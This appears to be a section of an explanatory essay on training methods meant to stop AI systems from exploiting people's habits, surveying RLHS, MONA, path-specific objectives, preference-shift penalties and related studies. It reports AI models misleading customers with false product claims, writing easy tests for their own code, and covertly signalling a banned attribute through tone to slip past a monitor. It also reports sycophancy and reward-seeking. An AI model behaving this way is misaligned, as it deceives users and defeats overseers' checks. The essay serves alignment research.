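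The transaction test has the same weakness. If a design misled all of the targeted 2% and nobody else, inconsistent choices would rise by only about 1.2 percentage points, because 38% of the targeted people would have chosen inconsistently anyway. An auditor would need roughly 24,000 people per design for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A design that misled some people and helped an equal number of others would pass the test no matter how many people took part.

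Auditors can detect targeting much more reliably if they know whom to examine. Suppose all the targeted users belong to an identifiable tenth of the population and make up one in five people in that group. A random sample of 30 from the group will then miss them only about 0.1% of the time. Choosing the right group is difficult because a system can pick out its targets by any feature that predicts a higher score, not just the features auditors might think to check, such as being a teenager or describing oneself as lonely.

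An auditor with access to the system can compare how it treats different users and read the most unusual cases first. Many of these will be harmless, because a system that serves people well also treats them differently. The auditor then has to simulate one of these users with a habit changed and check whether the special treatment still helps the system meet its objective.

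## Training that does not reward exploiting habits

An audit finds exploitation only after a system has learned it, and blocking one tactic often leads to another. Adding safety examples did little to stop the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment from encouraging vulnerable users, and KataGo lost to new attackers after training against old ones. Developers can instead change training so that exploiting a habit earns less reward. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this but have tested most of them only on simulated people.

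### Rating advice after seeing the result

Someone who rates a chatbot's advice as soon as they get it has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can earn a better rating by making that guess too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose having a language model simulate what the user does with the advice and what happens next, then showing the result to the rater before they judge the conversation. The chatbot's claims about a product don't affect how the product performs in the simulation, so a false claim can persuade the user to buy it without improving the outcome the rater sees.

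The main test was a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, but the customer could not. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

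Liang and colleagues trained small models with immediate and with delayed ratings, using a larger language model in place of human raters. With immediate ratings, simulated customers became more satisfied as training went on, but their purchases got worse. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on delayed ratings said that none did.

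Two hundred people then tried the trained chatbots:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that ran an A/B test on immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots and might have launched the worse one.

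The shop suits the method unusually well because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Simulating whether someone should leave a job is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. The method also reduced sycophancy only slightly outside the shop. On a public test where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on delayed ones.

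Delayed ratings can also reward a system for changing the people who give them. Bob would give a good rating after being converted to conspiracy theories, and so would Alice after being soothed about her diet. If the system has changed the rater, waiting longer makes the rating less trustworthy.

### Inferring benefit from return visits

A feed can't simulate the consequences of every post, but it can record when people come back. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that session lengths alone don't reveal how much of a session a person valued. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), all at Meta, try to estimate that value from the timing of return visits. They assume that a session which only satisfied an impulse briefly raises the chance that someone will return, and that a useful session raises it for longer.

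In their model, the rate at which someone opens the app at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σᵢ [*a*ᵢβ₁e^(−β₁*s*ᵢ) + *b*ᵢβ₂e^(−β₂*s*ᵢ)]

Here μ is the rate of visits unrelated to earlier ones, and *s*ᵢ is the time since session *i*. That session leads to an average of *a*ᵢ extra visits through impulse and *b*ᵢ through benefit. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁ and the benefit effect at the slower rate β₂. Most of the simulations use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If time is measured in days, the impulse effect falls to 2% of its initial strength after one day and the benefit effect to 37%. A visit the next day is therefore better evidence of benefit than a visit an hour later.

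The program compares the posts people saw with the timing of their later visits, estimates how much impulse and benefit each kind of post provides, and ranks by benefit alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that these estimates approach the true values with more data, if the model is correct and the two effects fade at different rates. In simulations, this ranking gave users the highest possible benefit. A ranking that combined impulse and benefit, as a stand-in for engagement, gave them about half as much once the two conflicted even slightly.

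The simulated users followed the model exactly, so the experiments show that the method can recover what the researchers built in. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that much data, so a company would have to pool data from similar users, as the paper suggests. The proof assumes that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real feeds react to recent visits.

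A more basic problem is that harmful habits can last. When the researchers made impulse and benefit fade at the same rate, the program could no longer separate the two. The researchers also left out long-term addiction, in which someone keeps returning no matter how bad the visits are. If a feed used this method, it could wrongly classify such a person as one of its best-served users.

### Ignoring gains from changing people

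Even with better measurement, a system still has an incentive to change people if doing so raises its score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove that incentive in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call something "delicate", such as a person's political beliefs, if it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what it should be. Their method rewards the system for the effects of its actions on its score, except those that come from changing something delicate. To calculate this, the developer simulates what the score would have been if the person's beliefs had developed as they would have under some default behavior.

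The feed described earlier gains clicks by making readers angry with political posts. Angry readers click on political posts 60% of the time and calm readers 20%, while both click on apolitical posts 30% of the time. If the developer scores every choice as if readers had stayed in the mood they were in when they opened the app, political posts score only 20% for readers who started calm, so the feed learns to show them apolitical posts. For readers who started angry, political posts still score 60%. The feed is no longer rewarded for making readers angry, but it is still rewarded for exploiting anger they already feel.

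Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the same point with a program trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which is worth 10 points, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary program pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A program with a path-specific objective takes the long path unless the person falls in for some other reason, in which case it takes the short one.

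They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. Preferences still drifted, though, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A feed that predicts well shows people the same topics repeatedly, which in this simulation narrows their interests whether or not training rewards it. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the side effects of accurate recommendations are harmless, and nobody has a general way to prove that.

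For effects that unfold over more than one step, experiments on people can't provide the numbers the method needs, even in principle. A developer has to rely on a simulation or make further assumptions about how people change.

### Looking one step ahead

A developer can avoid much of this calculation by rewarding only immediate results. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender showed left-wing users right-wing articles to get more clicks later. A recommender rewarded only for the next click would show a strongly left-wing user left-wing articles from the start, because each right-wing article would lose it 0.3 clicks on average and later clicks would not count.

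Shaping others' behavior usually lowers a system's reward at first and raises it later, so training with a short horizon removes the incentive to do it. A chatbot rated on each answer will still flatter users, because exploiting a habit they already have raises its reward immediately.

A short horizon also prevents a system from learning useful plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding an overseer's approval to the reward for each step. The overseer, which could be a person or another AI system, estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing what follows. The system can then learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

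In one test, a language model had to judge invented loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

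With ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that rewrote applications before deciding on them learned to covertly signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more skeptically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then used the difference in its decision. With MONA, the rewriting step received no reward for the later decision, and the decisions didn't depend on nationality. In a programming task, ordinary training taught a model to write easy tests for its own code. The MONA version earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by tests that neither version had seen.

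The approval has to be independent of the outcome. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based their approval of each rewritten application on how well a frozen copy of the model used it to decide. Because the frozen copy responded to tone, the model went back to conveying nationality through tone, in effect learning to exploit a partner with fixed behavior.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues see this as a warning about the delayed ratings in Liang and colleagues' method, since a rater who sees a good outcome may reward a strategy that nobody understands. But they acknowledge that MONA can't fix sycophancy, because a flattering answer works in a single step and training still rewards the system for winning the overseer's approval by any means. Delayed ratings work better than MONA against a false claim about a television, but MONA works better against a plan that pays off only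 several steps later.

MONA can also prevent a system from learning good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. For this reason, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough.

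### Penalizing changes in what people want

A feed can change people even when its training does not reward doing so, and developers can penalize the change itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each person's preferences and how they change over time. Developers can then simulate how a new recommender would affect the same users before launching it.

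The developer also chooses a "safe" way for preferences to develop, for comparison. The penalty is the engagement a feed gets from people whose preferences it has shaped, minus the engagement the same posts would have gotten if those preferences had developed safely. Suppose people click on 50 of 100 recommendations, but would have clicked on only 30 if their preferences had developed safely. The penalty is then 20 clicks. If the developer subtracts all of it, the feed gets credit for 30 clicks and gains nothing from having changed people's preferences, much as with a path-specific objective.

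This approach depends on which changes in people's preferences count as safe. The simplest test compares people's preferences with the ones they started with, but this treats all change as suspect, so a new parent who starts reading about babies' sleep would appear to have been manipulated. Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider how preferences would change if the feed recommended posts at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender.

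This allows for the new baby, but random posts aren't neutral either. If half the posts on a platform are angry, a random feed will show people many angry posts, and the "natural" change may be one nobody wants. Long-standing users may also have starting preferences that the feed helped create. Either comparison would also penalize a feed for introducing someone to jazz, even if they were grateful for it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will reject some harmless recommenders, because they would rather be too cautious than try to define which changes are good.

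In their simulation, a recommender with a long horizon drove nearly all users toward the same preferences, and one with a short horizon did so to a lesser degree. By their measure, the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the short-horizon one, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. The penalty's advantage is unsurprising, since the penalty and the measure are based on the same idea of safety. The short-horizon result is more informative because it confirms that a feed can push people in one direction without planning to.

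The network predicted the simulated users' preferences almost as well as someone who knew the rules by which those preferences changed. Real people could be harder to predict, especially if a new feed put them in situations missing from the records. Dezfouli and colleagues' learner models had the same weakness, but it would be more serious here because a feed trained to avoid the penalty could learn to cause changes the network fails to detect.

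### Practicing with different partners

A system that trains with only one partner can rely on that partner's habits. Training it with many kinds of partner may discourage exploitation, depending on what the system can find out about each one.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program meets three kinds of player equally often. One favors rock, one paper and one scissors, and each plays its favorite move half the time and each other move a quarter of the time. If the program plays one round against each stranger, it faces all three moves equally often, and any reply earns 0 on average. If it plays 200 rounds against each player, it can usually identify the player's favorite by counting moves for a few dozen rounds, then earn an average of 0.25 per round. Mixing the players therefore removes the reward for exploiting habits in single rounds, but in longer matches the program is still rewarded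 for learning to identify each player's habit.

Personalized products resemble the long match because the system can learn each user's habits. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, for example, learned to identify the few users who rewarded it for encouraging harmful plans. To prevent this, a developer would have to limit what the system knows about each user, which would also make it less useful.

Partners who learn can make exploitation unprofitable by responding to it. One way to train for this is LOLA, or learning with opponent-learning awareness, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its own policy θ₁ to raise its payoff *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other player's policy θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner raises

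*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects from the other player's next learning step. That change depends partly on θ₁, so the learner takes into account how its own behavior will teach the other player to act. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners usually come to cooperate and to answer defection with defection. Two ordinary learners usually end up defecting.

But anticipating how someone will learn can also help a program exploit them, as Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper did. Two LOLA learners cooperate because each can punish the other for defecting. The user of a feed can do little except leave, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the feed can take all of the user's net benefit despite that threat. Training a system with simulated users who quit would therefore teach it not to drive people away, but not necessarily to leave them better off.

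Varied training may also favor unwanted general strategies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If a system trains in 100 equally common environments, a trick that works in one of them earns reward in only 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards and providing it can earn reward in all of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

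Evidence about whether real models become reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later snapshots of o3 gave more weight to what they believed the grader would reward. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't refute the original result. Neither experiment compared more and less varied training, so neither tests the prediction directly.

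If the prediction is right, training with many partners could stop a system from relying on one person's habits but teach it to look for habits in every partner. Developers would then need to train with varied partners and use a reward that doesn't increase when the system exploits the habits it finds.

### Training on principles

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models not to be sycophantic. That rule was already in place when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, so a published rule is not enough when the training reward favors flattery.

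The rule has to affect training, and what the model learns has to carry over to situations the developers didn't anticipate. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of carryover on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehavior to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's test score but not its behavior in separate audits. For this problem, learning to reason about good conduct seems to have carried over better than practicing the right answers.

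Such results may depend heavily on the model and the training data. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI study that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. With one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the training improved behavior in areas it hadn't covered and made the model harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effects on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their invented training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

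These experiments concern good behavior in general, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to exploiting habits. A truthful chatbot would not invent an 8K television, but a companion app can reply to a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" without saying anything false. To test whether training on principles helps in such cases, researchers would have to train a model on them, then reward it for longer conversations and see whether it starts making it harder for users to leave.

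### Defenses on the person's side

People can protect themselves without waiting for developers to change how systems are trained. An advertiser, for example, can switch to a bidding program with low swap regret. A person can't so easily replace the way they learn, but they can become less predictable or reveal less about themselves.

If the rock-heavy player in rock-paper-scissors chooses at random in 80% of rounds and follows the old habit in the rest, a best response earns only 0.05 per round instead of 0.25. The player loses nothing by making this change against an opponent who plays at random, because every move does equally well against that opponent.

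Clicking at random is an unattractive way to hide habits from a feed. Suppose someone clicks at random half the time and follows their usual habits otherwise. The difference between their click rates for two kinds of post shrinks by half, so the feed needs about four times as many observations to detect it equally well. A large platform with years of records can easily collect that many, and the person will still click most on the same kinds of post as before. Half of their clicks will also lead to posts they didn't choose. To hide a habit completely, they would have to click at random all the time, which would make the feed useless to them.

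Hiding behavior is more practical. Someone can log out, delete their history or choose a feed without personalized ranking, which Meta must now offer teenagers. This makes individual targeting harder, but it keeps the feed from detecting a love of gardening as well as a weakness for angry headlines. It also does nothing about habits that most people share, such as leaving a pre-ticked box ticked, which a company can exploit without knowing anything about the visitor.

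People can choose more precisely what to reveal to a chatbot. Someone who wants an honest opinion of an essay can leave out that they wrote it, which should make the chatbot less likely to flatter them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a user profile made inappropriate agreement more common, so withholding one should often help. But the profile might also include the user's diabetes, and without that information the chatbot could recommend the wrong diet.
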